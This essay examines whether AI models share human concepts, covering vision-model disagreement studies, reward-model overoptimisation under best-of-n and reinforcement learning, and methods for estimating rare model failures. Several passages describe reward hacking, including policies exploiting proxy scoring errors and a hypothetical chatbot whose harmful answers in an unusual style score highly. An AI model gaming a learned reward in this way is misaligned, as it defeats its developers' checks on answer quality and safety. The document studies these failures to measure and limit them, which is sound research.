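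The near-chance figures are less striking than they look, because the experiment's design forced the average over the four models to be 50 percent. Two models gave different answers for each picture, and each person had to choose one of those answers, so exactly one of the two models agreed with that person, whatever the person saw. The four published figures do average 50.0 percent.

No model did much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues point out that a model with human-like categories could have scored well on these pictures. In their simulations, such a model scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent, and the models that disagreed with it would have scored below 50 percent. None of the four had categories close enough to people's to stand out in this way.

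The researchers also tested 17 robust models that weren't used to make the pictures, so nothing forced their average to be 50 percent. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7 to 73.2 percent. On average, a model agreed with an individual person on 67.3 percent of pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3 percent. This 14-point gap is probably the best single measure of the mismatch, because it allows for variation between people and doesn't depend on pictures aimed at the model being tested.

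Among the 17 models, those more robust to small changes in photographs were no closer to human judgments on the new pictures. The training worked as intended within its range, but outside that range it didn't teach the models where one category ends and another begins, although people mostly had no trouble deciding.

Someone who weights inputs by frequency could accept these results and remain unconcerned, because the pictures came from a search for disagreement and a camera would almost never produce one like them. The four models classified between 71.0 and 79.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly when choosing among a thousand categories. But the study does count against the claim that people's concepts stop applying as soon as inputs become strange, since people classified these very strange pictures consistently.

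People could not answer "neither", so ten of them may all have chosen "lion" over "container ship" for a furry blob that none of them would call a lion unprompted. But agreement remained near chance when people said they were certain, and it is hard to believe that all of those answers were forced.

### Comparing average judgments

The vision models in that study only classify pictures, and much more capable general models now exist. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 50 of these with people, using 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning. Participants in these experiments judge, for example, how much someone is to blame for an accident, or what a person in a video is trying to do. The models were released between April 2024 and April 2026, so the set doesn't include the strongest current ones.

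For each experiment, the researchers calculated *R*², the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's. A value of 1 means the model's averages rise and fall exactly in step with people's. The researchers also split the human participants into two random halves and compared them to find out how high a model could reasonably score.

| Type of experiment | Best model compared with people | One half of people compared with the other |
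|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The figures in the last column can be high even when people disagree about each question. Suppose 60 percent of participants blame the driver in one story and 30 percent do in another. If the participants are split at random into two large halves, each half will produce roughly those percentages, so the halves will match well even though people disagree about both stories. Wu and colleagues measured how far models depart from a stable pattern of human answers, like the split over olives.

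They also compared the full distributions of answers. On text experiments, the lowest divergence between a model and people was 0.10, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.05 between two halves of the human participants. By this measure, models are fairly close to people on text but much further away on video, where the figures are 0.25 and 0.07.

Noise in the original experiments doesn't seem to explain the gap. The researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62 on the same experiments.

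The evidence doesn't suggest that models differ from people because they reason better, but it is limited, since only 11 of the experiments reported how often people were right. In those, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also tended to resemble people more in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them. If better reasoning caused the mismatch, we would expect it to resemble them less.

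Correlation does not measure whether a model's ratings are consistently higher or lower than people's. If a model assigned 20 points more blame than people did in every story, its *R*² could still be 1, even though it would condemn many people whom human judges would excuse. Correlation is also a poor guide to whether concepts match, because a model may share people's concept of blame but misjudge what happened in the video. Gemini's lowest scores were on physical reasoning, which suggests that such misjudgments explain some of the mismatch.

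### Signs of closer agreement

Other results show models agreeing with people quite well. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from Rosch's experiments of the 1970s, in which people judged how typical items were of their categories. One set covers 48 items in eight categories, and another covers 552 items in ten. The models broadly reproduced the boundaries between human categories but did less well on finer distinctions, such as a robin being more typical than other birds.

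This fits the results on implausible members. People mention Rosch's items all the time, whereas the question about olives and vehicles was designed to avoid such familiar items. A model could learn from text which things people usually group together and still have no firm boundary where people never needed to state one.

Agreement has also been improving. Wu and colleagues found that larger models matched people better on text, images and video, although progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics and coding. They suggest this is because developers can automatically check answers when training models on mathematics, but cannot do the same for judgments about blame.

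Developers can also train a model directly on human judgments. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a method that uses THINGS, a dataset from cognitive scientists, to bring a vision model's internal representations closer to the way people organise objects. The model originally placed pictures of a buffalo, a spider and some grass close together. After training, it placed them far apart, and its representations formed distinct groups such as animals, food and furniture.

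Reznik and colleagues mention another promising approach, which is to use classifiers that choose the category most likely to have generated a picture. Earlier research found that large classifiers of this type make errors much like people's, but nobody has yet shown whether they would do better on pictures designed to make models disagree.

These improvements concern both how similar things seem and which category they belong to, and the two can differ. People would probably say that a fibreglass cow looks more like a cow than a spider does, but that it still isn't a cow. A model whose internal map copied human similarity perfectly might place the statue among the cows, so someone would still have to check what the model called the statue.

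## Does acting on a concept change which inputs occur?

So far the cow model has labelled whatever pictures the cars sent. Suppose a calendar publisher asks the company for a picture of a cow. The company has the model score each picture for how cow-like it is, and sends the publisher the highest-scoring one. If pictures the model mistakes for cows tend to score well, the publisher is far more likely to receive one than if the company had picked a picture at random from the stream.

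### Picking the best of many

In the stream, 1 picture in 1,000 shows a statue. Assume that statues score higher than anything else, which is plausible, since a statue stands still, faces the road and has a perfect outline. The best of *n* pictures is then a statue whenever the *n* pictures include one, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 9.5 percent for *n* = 100 and 63 percent for *n* = 1,000. Without the assumption about scores, these figures are upper limits. If statues scored no differently from other pictures, their share would stay at 0.1 percent, and if they scored lowest, a search would almost never return one. Picking the best of *n* can't make any kind of picture more than *n* times as common, so min(1, *Mε*) covers this shift, with *M* = *n*.

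The search also finds real cows. Suppose again that 10 pictures in 1,000 show a cow, never together with a statue, and that cows outscore everything except statues. The publisher gets a picture of a real cow if the *n* pictures include a cow and no statue, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.989ⁿ.

| Pictures searched | Publisher gets a statue | Publisher gets a cow | Publisher gets neither |
|---|---|---|---|
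| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 89.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 57.4% | 33.1% |
| 239 | 21.3% | 71.6% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The chance of a real cow peaks at about 72 percent, when the company searches 239 pictures, and then falls towards zero. The model's disagreement rate on the stream is 0.1 percent in every row.

Someone who counts inputs by how often they occur can accept all of this. They would now count the pictures the publisher sees, and a search of 1,000 pictures produces too many mistakes for any sensible tolerance. But the distribution of those pictures depends on the model and on *n*, so the company can't sample it before choosing both. If the company has only pictures from the stream, it needs a much stricter test. To keep mistakes below 1 percent of the chosen pictures when *n* is 1,000, whatever the scores, the disagreement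 rate on the stream must be about 1 in 100,000 or lower. To show that with 95 percent confidence, the company needs about 300,000 test pictures without an error.

Unlike picking pictures from the stream, other ways of acting on a concept can produce pictures that the stream couldn't otherwise contain. If the company paid its drivers for every picture the model marked, some of them would soon park outside farm shops or buy a fibreglass cow to get more pictures marked.

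### Optimising a learned score

Developers of language models often search for high scores in this way. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. The reward model stands in for the human concept of a good answer. Developers can then generate *n* answers and keep the highest-scoring one (*best-of-n*), or use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers.

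Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the search continues. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so a large reward model played the part of the people, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences. When they searched harder for answers the proxy scored highly, the large model's score for those answers rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n*, it followed the curve

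*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original, and *α* and *β* are constants for each proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). In best-of-*n* the divergence is about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 3.6 for *n* = 100 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

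They explain the fall in much the same way as the table of statues. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and a hard enough search will return answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models give very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and found that reward models can agree in tests but disagree in use. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in random seeds. When judging summaries, the medium-sized models had an average accuracy of 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs (the first stage of training, on general text) each picked the best of 16 summaries,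 they picked different ones more than half the time.

Some of those choices may have been near-ties, but models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen summaries significantly lower scores than the model that picked them did. Reinforcement learning against one reward model made the reward models' rankings agree even less. This is also underspecification, but here training itself moves the language model towards answers on which the reward models disagree.

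Averaging several reward models helped, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, but it couldn't remove mistakes they all shared. Language models trained against these averages still wrote summaries that were too long when the goal was quality and too short when the goal was factual accuracy.

These were small models by current standards, but later work has found the same problem in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods that train no separate reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a language model kept producing a pattern that received inflated scores until its training collapsed.

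More search doesn't always do harm in the end. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that for best-of-*n* and some related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as the search grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. For the calendar publisher, quality rises and then falls because statues score highest. If statues scored lowest, searching more pictures would always help.

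### Low error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when a small average error in a learned reward guarantees a good result. Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the true reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *R̂*(*s*, *a*) the learned reward. The training data come from a distribution *D* over situation-action pairs. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret here runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

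The distribution *D* is *safe*, for an error tolerance *ε* and a regret limit *L*, if the following holds for every possible *R̂*. Whenever

the average of |*R̂*(*s*, *a*) − *R*(*s*, *a*)| / (range of *R*) under *D* ≤ *ε*

any policy that is optimal according to *R̂* has a true regret below *L*. The inequality is the distribution-weighted criterion, with scores in place of yes-or-no answers. The definition therefore asks when a match by that criterion is enough for someone who is going to act on the concept.

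Fluri and colleagues prove that if every pair has a probability above zero, a small enough *ε* always makes *D* safe. As the average error approaches zero, the error on each pair has to approach zero too, and eventually *R̂* can't favour a bad policy. Their bound on how small *ε* must be is

*ε* < (1 − *γ*)/√2 × (range of *J*)/(range of *R*) × (smallest *D*(*s*, *a*)) × *L*

The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and *J* is a policy's total discounted reward. The range of *J* can't exceed the range of *R* divided by 1 − *γ*, so the factors before the smallest probability multiply to at most 1/√2, or about 0.71.

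If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range, even in the most favourable case. Fluri and colleagues show that no bound of this kind could be looser by more than a factor of √2. Collecting more balanced data doesn't help much, because 1,000 situations with 1,000 actions each make a million pairs, and the rarest of a million pairs can't have a probability above one in a million.

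When the average error is that small, the error cannot be large anywhere. The guarantee therefore comes from a requirement that is formally distribution-weighted but almost as strict as the support-wide criterion.

In practice developers accept some fixed error *ε*, and *D* can then be unsafe. This happens whenever some policy has a regret of at least *L* and the pairs it visits have a total probability below *ε* under *D*. To see why, suppose *R̂* equals *R* except on those pairs, where it gives the highest possible reward. The average error is still below *ε*, but no policy scores better than the bad one under *R̂*.

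In the calendar example, the publisher wants cows, and statues make up 0.1 percent of the stream. If *ε* is 1 percent, a model that gives statues the highest scores is accurate enough to pass, even though always sending a statue is the worst policy for the publisher.

Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain hardly any answers in that style, so a reward model could score them highly with almost no effect on its average error. If at least 1/*ε* bad policies have no pairs in common, no data distribution is safe. When *ε* is 1 percent, 100 such styles are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1 percent or less of any dataset.

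Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, typically the language model before reinforcement learning. With this penalty, a small enough error guarantees lower regret than the reference policy's, unless the reference policy is already the best choice once the penalty is included. But for any fixed error, *D* is still unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to everything the worst policy does. In training on human preferences with the usual KL penalty, *D* is unsafe if each prompt has a bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri and colleagues expect this to be common, because language models give nearly all possible answers a tiny probability.

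A rough calculation shows why the penalty may not be enough. A policy that always gives an answer of probability *p* has a KL divergence of ln(1/*p*), which is only 13.8 when *p* is one in a million. If the average error is 1 percent of the reward's range, the error on that answer could be as large as 10,000 times the range. A mistaken score of that size would easily outweigh a penalty of ordinary strength.

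In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri stresses that this is a worst-case analysis. One bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Deep learning often does better than the worst case, and Fluri leaves open how far these failures explain the faults people see in practice. A network that has learned to give low scores to harmful answers written in many styles will probably do the same for a new style. The over-optimisation experiments show that ordinary training produces reward models with exploitable errors, though not errors as extreme as those in the proofs.

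### Limiting the search

One remedy is to search fewer pictures. If the disagreement rate on the stream is *ε*, the best of *n* pictures is a mistake with probability at most *nε*, so the distribution-weighted criterion still works as long as *nε* is below the tolerance. A company that accepts a statue 1 percent of the time can search 10 pictures. But nine times out of ten, the publisher would then get a picture with no cow or statue.

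The company would do better to send the first picture that the model marks as a cow, however long that takes. Of every 11 pictures the model marks, 10 show real cows, so the publisher gets a real cow about 91 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the best possible *n*. When the company uses the label to accept or reject each picture, statues are as common among the pictures it sends as among all marked pictures. It can measure that share by checking a sample of marked pictures.

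A pass mark is less useful when quality varies a lot among the answers that pass. Khalaf and colleagues instead look for the point at which more search stops helping. Their method, HedgeTune, finds this point using examples with both proxy and true scores, so somebody has to supply true scores for high-scoring answers as well as ordinary ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful amount of search to the amount of human feedback. If the reward model learned from *m* comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

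√min(ln *m*, *K*)

Searching beyond *K* ≈ ln *m* adds little and risks over-optimisation. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in results in tests that used a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *m*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. The logarithm limits search less than it appears to, because the divergence in best-of-*n* grows like ln *n*, so *n* can grow as a power of *m*. However, the theory behind the formula models the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. It therefore doesn't account for cases like the statues, where a whole class of inputs scores well for the same bad reason.

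### Keeping outputs near familiar data

A KL penalty lets the search go on but limits how far the answers can drift. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(score/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that errors on high-scoring answers therefore count exponentially more than errors on ordinary ones.

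Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a limit on the resulting damage. The true reward lost by optimising the proxy is at most a constant, times the standard deviation of the true reward, times the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. If no score is larger than *B* in either direction, the constant is at most

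exp(2*B*/*λ*)/*λ*

With *B* = 1, this is about 7 for *λ* = 1, about 109 for *λ* = 0.5 and almost 5 billion for *λ* = 0.1. A strong penalty restores the distribution-weighted criterion, because a small average error on familiar answers then guarantees a small loss, but if the penalty is weak, the guarantee is useless for any error a developer could realistically achieve. This is consistent with Fluri and colleagues' negative result, which allows scores of any size.

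A different penalty limits the growth of rare answers much more. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the χ² divergence, so an answer's probability grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, a KL penalty could make an answer up to about 22,000 times as probable as before, while a χ² penalty could make it at most 11 times as probable. Under the χ² penalty, statues that began at 0.1 percent would stay at or below 1.1 percent.

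Huang and colleagues built this penalty into a method for choosing among generated answers and tested it on school mathematics problems. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* gave more correct answers at first and then fewer, while their method levelled off without declining.

Staying close to familiar data has a price when good answers are rare in those data. Huang and colleagues measure this with a *coverage* number, *C*, which is larger when the reference model seldom gives the answers one wants. They prove that no method for choosing among answers can guarantee a shortfall below

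¼√(*C* × mean squared error)

For a publisher who always wants a real cow, *C* is 100, because cows appear in 1 percent of pictures. If the model's only mistake is scoring statues 1 instead of 0, its mean squared error is 0.001, and the formula gives about 8 percentage points. Sending the first picture the model marks falls short by about 9 points, so little more can be gained in the worst case without new information.

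### Collecting new labels

Mistakes are easier to find once the search has begun, because the search makes them more common. If the company picks the best of 1,000 pictures five times, there is a 99.3 percent chance that at least one of the five is a statue. A person checking pictures at random would have to look at 5,000 to have the same chance of finding one. The company can then correct the label, retrain the model and search again.

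Gao and colleagues estimated how much collecting fresh labels would add in reinforcement learning. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting a total movement of *d* into *k* equal rounds, with fresh labels for each, raises the final true score by *βd* ln *k*. Each extra round therefore adds less than the one before, and going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much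 better than training it only on the latest labels.

Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach, while models that carried on from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. The experiments used very small models (the language model had 410 million parameters), so larger ones may recover more easily.

Fresh labels cover the last version's outputs, and the next version's outputs will be somewhat different. The distribution-weighted criterion therefore applies again only if each round changes the outputs very little, or once retraining no longer changes them. Suppose the company has corrected the statues, and the highest scores now go to cows painted on milk lorries, which appear in 1 picture in 10,000. The highest-scoring of 1,000 pictures will then be a lorry about 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for statues before the correction,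 and another round would reduce this further. A calendar publisher can wait for that round because the stakes are low.

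## Can agreement on untested inputs be established?

The company discovered the statues and milk lorries because a search kept returning them. It would rather know beforehand how often its model disagrees with people, and on which pictures. The simplest way to find out is to check a random sample of pictures.

### What random testing can show

Suppose the model disagrees with people on a share *ε* of inputs. The probability that *n* independent samples contain no disagreement is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one, the company needs this to be at most 0.05, so

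*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ 3/*ε*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *ε*) is close to −*ε* when *ε* is small. Testing for the statues, which appear in 1 picture in 1,000, takes 2,995 pictures. Testing for a disagreement on one input in a million takes about 3 million inputs, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. At one picture per second, a person could test for the statues in 50 minutes, but would need about 95 years without a break to test for the one-in-a-billion disagreement.

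A popular system can receive 3 billion inputs in days, but nobody labels them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, a fault with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

Estimating the rate of disagreement takes more labels than finding one disagreement. With *n* labeled inputs and a true disagreement rate of *ε*, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(*nε*) of the true rate. A tester needs about 100 disagreements to bring that down to 10 percent, which for the statues means 100,000 pictures.

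### Estimating rare outputs

A tester can make rare cases common on purpose and then correct for having done so. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws inputs from a distribution *Q* that contains more disagreements than *P*, and gives each disagreement a weight that undoes the change:

estimated *P*(*f* ≠ *h*) = (1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the sampled inputs where *f*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)

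Suppose each test picture has a 50 percent chance of showing a statue, compared with 0.1 percent on the road. Each statue has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Among 1,000 test pictures, the model gets about 500 statues wrong, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 3 percent of that rate. Testing on randomly chosen road pictures would take about a million pictures to be as precise.

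The method can fail without warning. If the test set has plenty of statues but no milk lorries, the estimate leaves out the lorries, and its standard error looks just as small. The difficulty is finding a *Q* that covers all the ways the model can go wrong.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, search for such a distribution automatically. They keep the prompt fixed, so outputs vary only through the model's random choice of words. They adjust the model's parameters until the rare output becomes much more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each output by how probable it was under the original. If they change the parameters too much, the altered model produces only the few versions of the event that are easiest to find, so they limit the adjustment when the weights become unstable.

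They tested more than 300 events on two small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to adjust the model. The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error across runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That would usually be accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not one in 10 million from one in 50 million.

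Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their method generates many outputs in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the partial outputs that seem most likely to lead to the rare event and drop some of the others. It divides the weight of each copied output among its copies. On one story prompt for a very small model, where a toxic story had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Individual estimates, each from 14,336 samples, still varied by more than the probability itself.

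This method lets people reuse the same samples if they change their minds about what counts as toxic. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition on another prompt, the versions of the method guided by the model's internal representations stayed within about 2 percent of the right answer. Two methods that had targeted their samples at the original definition gave estimates about 60 percent too low. This matters for concepts because people often work out what they mean only after seeing some odd cases.

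Disagreement between a model and a person usually depends on the input rather than on the model's random choice of words. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study rare outputs that depend on the input, using models of one, two and four layers. They estimate how often a random input makes a given word, or piece of a word, the model's top choice, when the true probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, on which a one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times.

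Their own method divides one rare event into a series of commoner ones. If *s* measures how close the model comes to choosing the word, and *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L*ₖ are rising levels of *s* that end at the event itself, then

Pr(*s* ≥ *L*ₖ) = Pr(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × Pr(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × Pr(*s* ≥ *L*ₖ | *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁)

Nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten have a combined probability of one in a billion, and a tester needs only a few samples to estimate the probability of each step. With this method, the tester looks for these near misses among the model's internal activations instead of among texts.

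The methods Parulekar and Liu compared made different errors. Those that searched for inputs often found none for the rarest words and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer might mistake for safety. A method that recombined parts of recorded activations, as if the parts varied independently, tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words. Parulekar and Liu's own estimates centred closer to the truth but varied more from word to word. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on how bad each error would be. If a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm, the method that overestimates may be better.

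It may even be possible to avoid sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use a network's parameters to calculate roughly how the spread of activations changes from layer to layer. With about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, they estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30 percent. They used untrained networks with random parameters and inputs from a known formula, and they expect that extending the method to trained networks will require information about how training shaped the parameters.

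Another option is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability *p* that each test query produces a harmful answer, including for queries whose sampled answer was harmless. They converted *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). At high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so they fitted a line to the ten highest-scoring queries and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time.

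The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and it works best when the worst queries are more extreme versions of the tested ones. Pictures of statues are a different kind of input, so a line fitted to the model's near misses on 500 pictures of fields and cows could not be relied on to predict how the model handles them.

All these methods also need a program that can recognise the event, such as the appearance of a word or a high score from a toxicity classifier. To estimate *P*(*f* ≠ *h*), the company would need a program that gives the person's answer. It could use a slower, better model, but it would then be estimating the rate of disagreement with that model rather than with the person.

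### When a short test is enough

Schools test students' understanding with a small number of questions. A teacher may be satisfied that a student understands haiku after a definition and a few examples. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why such a short test is reasonable for people but may not be for models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that classifies each example or definition as valid or invalid, much like *f* and *h*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions that nobody who misunderstands the concept in one of these ways could answer entirely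 correctly.

If children who misunderstand "cow" only ever include horses or leave out brown cows, a picture of a horse and a picture of a brown cow are enough to test any child. The company's model would pass this test and still mark statues as cows, because its mistake isn't one that children make. A keystone set chosen for people works for models only if every misunderstanding a model could have is one that people could have too.

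Mancoridis and colleagues use the word *potemkin* for a case that a model gets wrong although it has answered the keystone questions correctly. To look for potemkins, they treated a correct definition as the keystone and asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to say whether examples fit the concept, write new examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

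| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong | Range of rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47–0.66 |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23–0.62 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29–0.52 |

The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing, which would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, has a rate of 1. The other two rates are shares of wrong answers, without the doubling.

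Requiring correct answers to several classification questions as well as a correct definition helped only modestly. GPT-4o also contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time when asked to produce an example of a concept and later asked whether it was one. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2 percent of the time. A model that changes its answer has no fixed *f* to compare with *h*, at least for those examples.

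A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that a definition may not be a keystone even for people, because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also objects that the study didn't measure how often people who can define a concept make mistakes on the same tasks. The writer suspects that the doubling was meant to make the numbers look bigger and halves all three rates, though Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the one for classification. The writer still guesses that people would get fewer than 20 to 30 percent wrong.

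If students can recite definitions they don't understand, that weakens the claim that only models make these mistakes. But it doesn't justify relying on the short test, because a correct definition would then be poor evidence that a person or a model understands the concept.

The seven models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the rates are out of date. But there is some later evidence of a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context but couldn't reliably judge definitions whose context was right. They had trouble noticing omissions and rejected some correct definitions. Newer models have also put words in the category "vehicles", a mistake that a teacher would be unlikely to test for in an exam.

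### Tests that separate candidates

A tester who suspects a particular mistake can choose inputs that would reveal it. Cognitive scientists call an input designed to make two models disagree a *controversial stimulus*. For example, one robust classifier labeled synthetic pictures as a lion, while another labeled the same pictures as a container ship.

Finding inputs on which two models differ reduces the number of labels a person has to provide. If two cow models differ only on statues, a person labelling random road pictures needs about 3,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of including one that separates the models. A computer can compare the models' answers without knowing which is right, so it can run both models on millions of unlabelled or newly generated pictures and show the person one on which they differ. This search won't find a mistake that both models make.

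*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure with a guarantee. The tester lists candidate accounts of how a system works, all of which fit the data so far. The tester then finds the smallest intervention, or change to the features of a known case, for which two candidates predict different results, tries it on the real system, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. This repeats until the remaining candidates agree on every intervention below a chosen size.

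Suppose the company starts from a picture of a living cow on grass and considers three rules its model might follow:

| Candidate rule | Living cow on grass | Statue on grass | Living cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow-shaped | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow-shaped and living | cow | no cow | cow |
| Cow-shaped and on grass | cow | cow | no cow |

Two edited pictures are enough to tell the candidate concepts apart. If the model answers "cow" to both, only "cow-shaped" fits its answers, and the company can predict without a test that the model would also label a cow statue on a beach as a cow.

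Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that this kind of prediction is right for every permitted intervention up to the chosen cost, provided the true account was on the list. Ordinary test data can't guarantee this. If two candidates fit all the data but differ on a share *r* of the interventions, any answer a learner settles on must disagree with at least one candidate on at least *r*/2 of the interventions, and that candidate could be the true one. More data of the same kind doesn't help if it never includes the cases where the candidates differ.

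They tested the procedure on neural networks that read images of three digits, in which ink colour correlated with the size of the digit. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no mistakes on held-out images. On images with a single digit edited, however, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes 26 percent of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what each network was responding to, and every certificate was correct when the true account of the network was among the candidates.

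If the condition about the list fails, the test can give a wrong answer. Suppose the cow model follows the rule "cow-shaped, and either living or on grass". It answers "cow" to both edited pictures, so the company concludes that the model's rule is "cow-shaped". But the model would answer "no cow" to a statue on a beach. Khanzadeh and colleagues found the same problem in networks that bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate relied. Some certificates were then worthless, and the procedure itself gave no sign of this. Trying 20 more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69 percent of the worthless certificates.

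In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo explains that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the test had practically no chance of revealing that the claim was false. By this standard, the company's 500 pictures are poor evidence that its model excludes statues, since a model that marks every statue had a 61 percent chance of passing. A test with 20 pictures of statues would be severe, because that model would get all 20 wrong.

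The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues apply the principle to claims that neural networks recognise objects as people do. In one experiment, people and networks learned categories that depended on how an object's parts were arranged, such as which part was on top. Both did well on new objects with the same arrangement. When the researchers kept the parts but changed their arrangement, only the people changed their answers.

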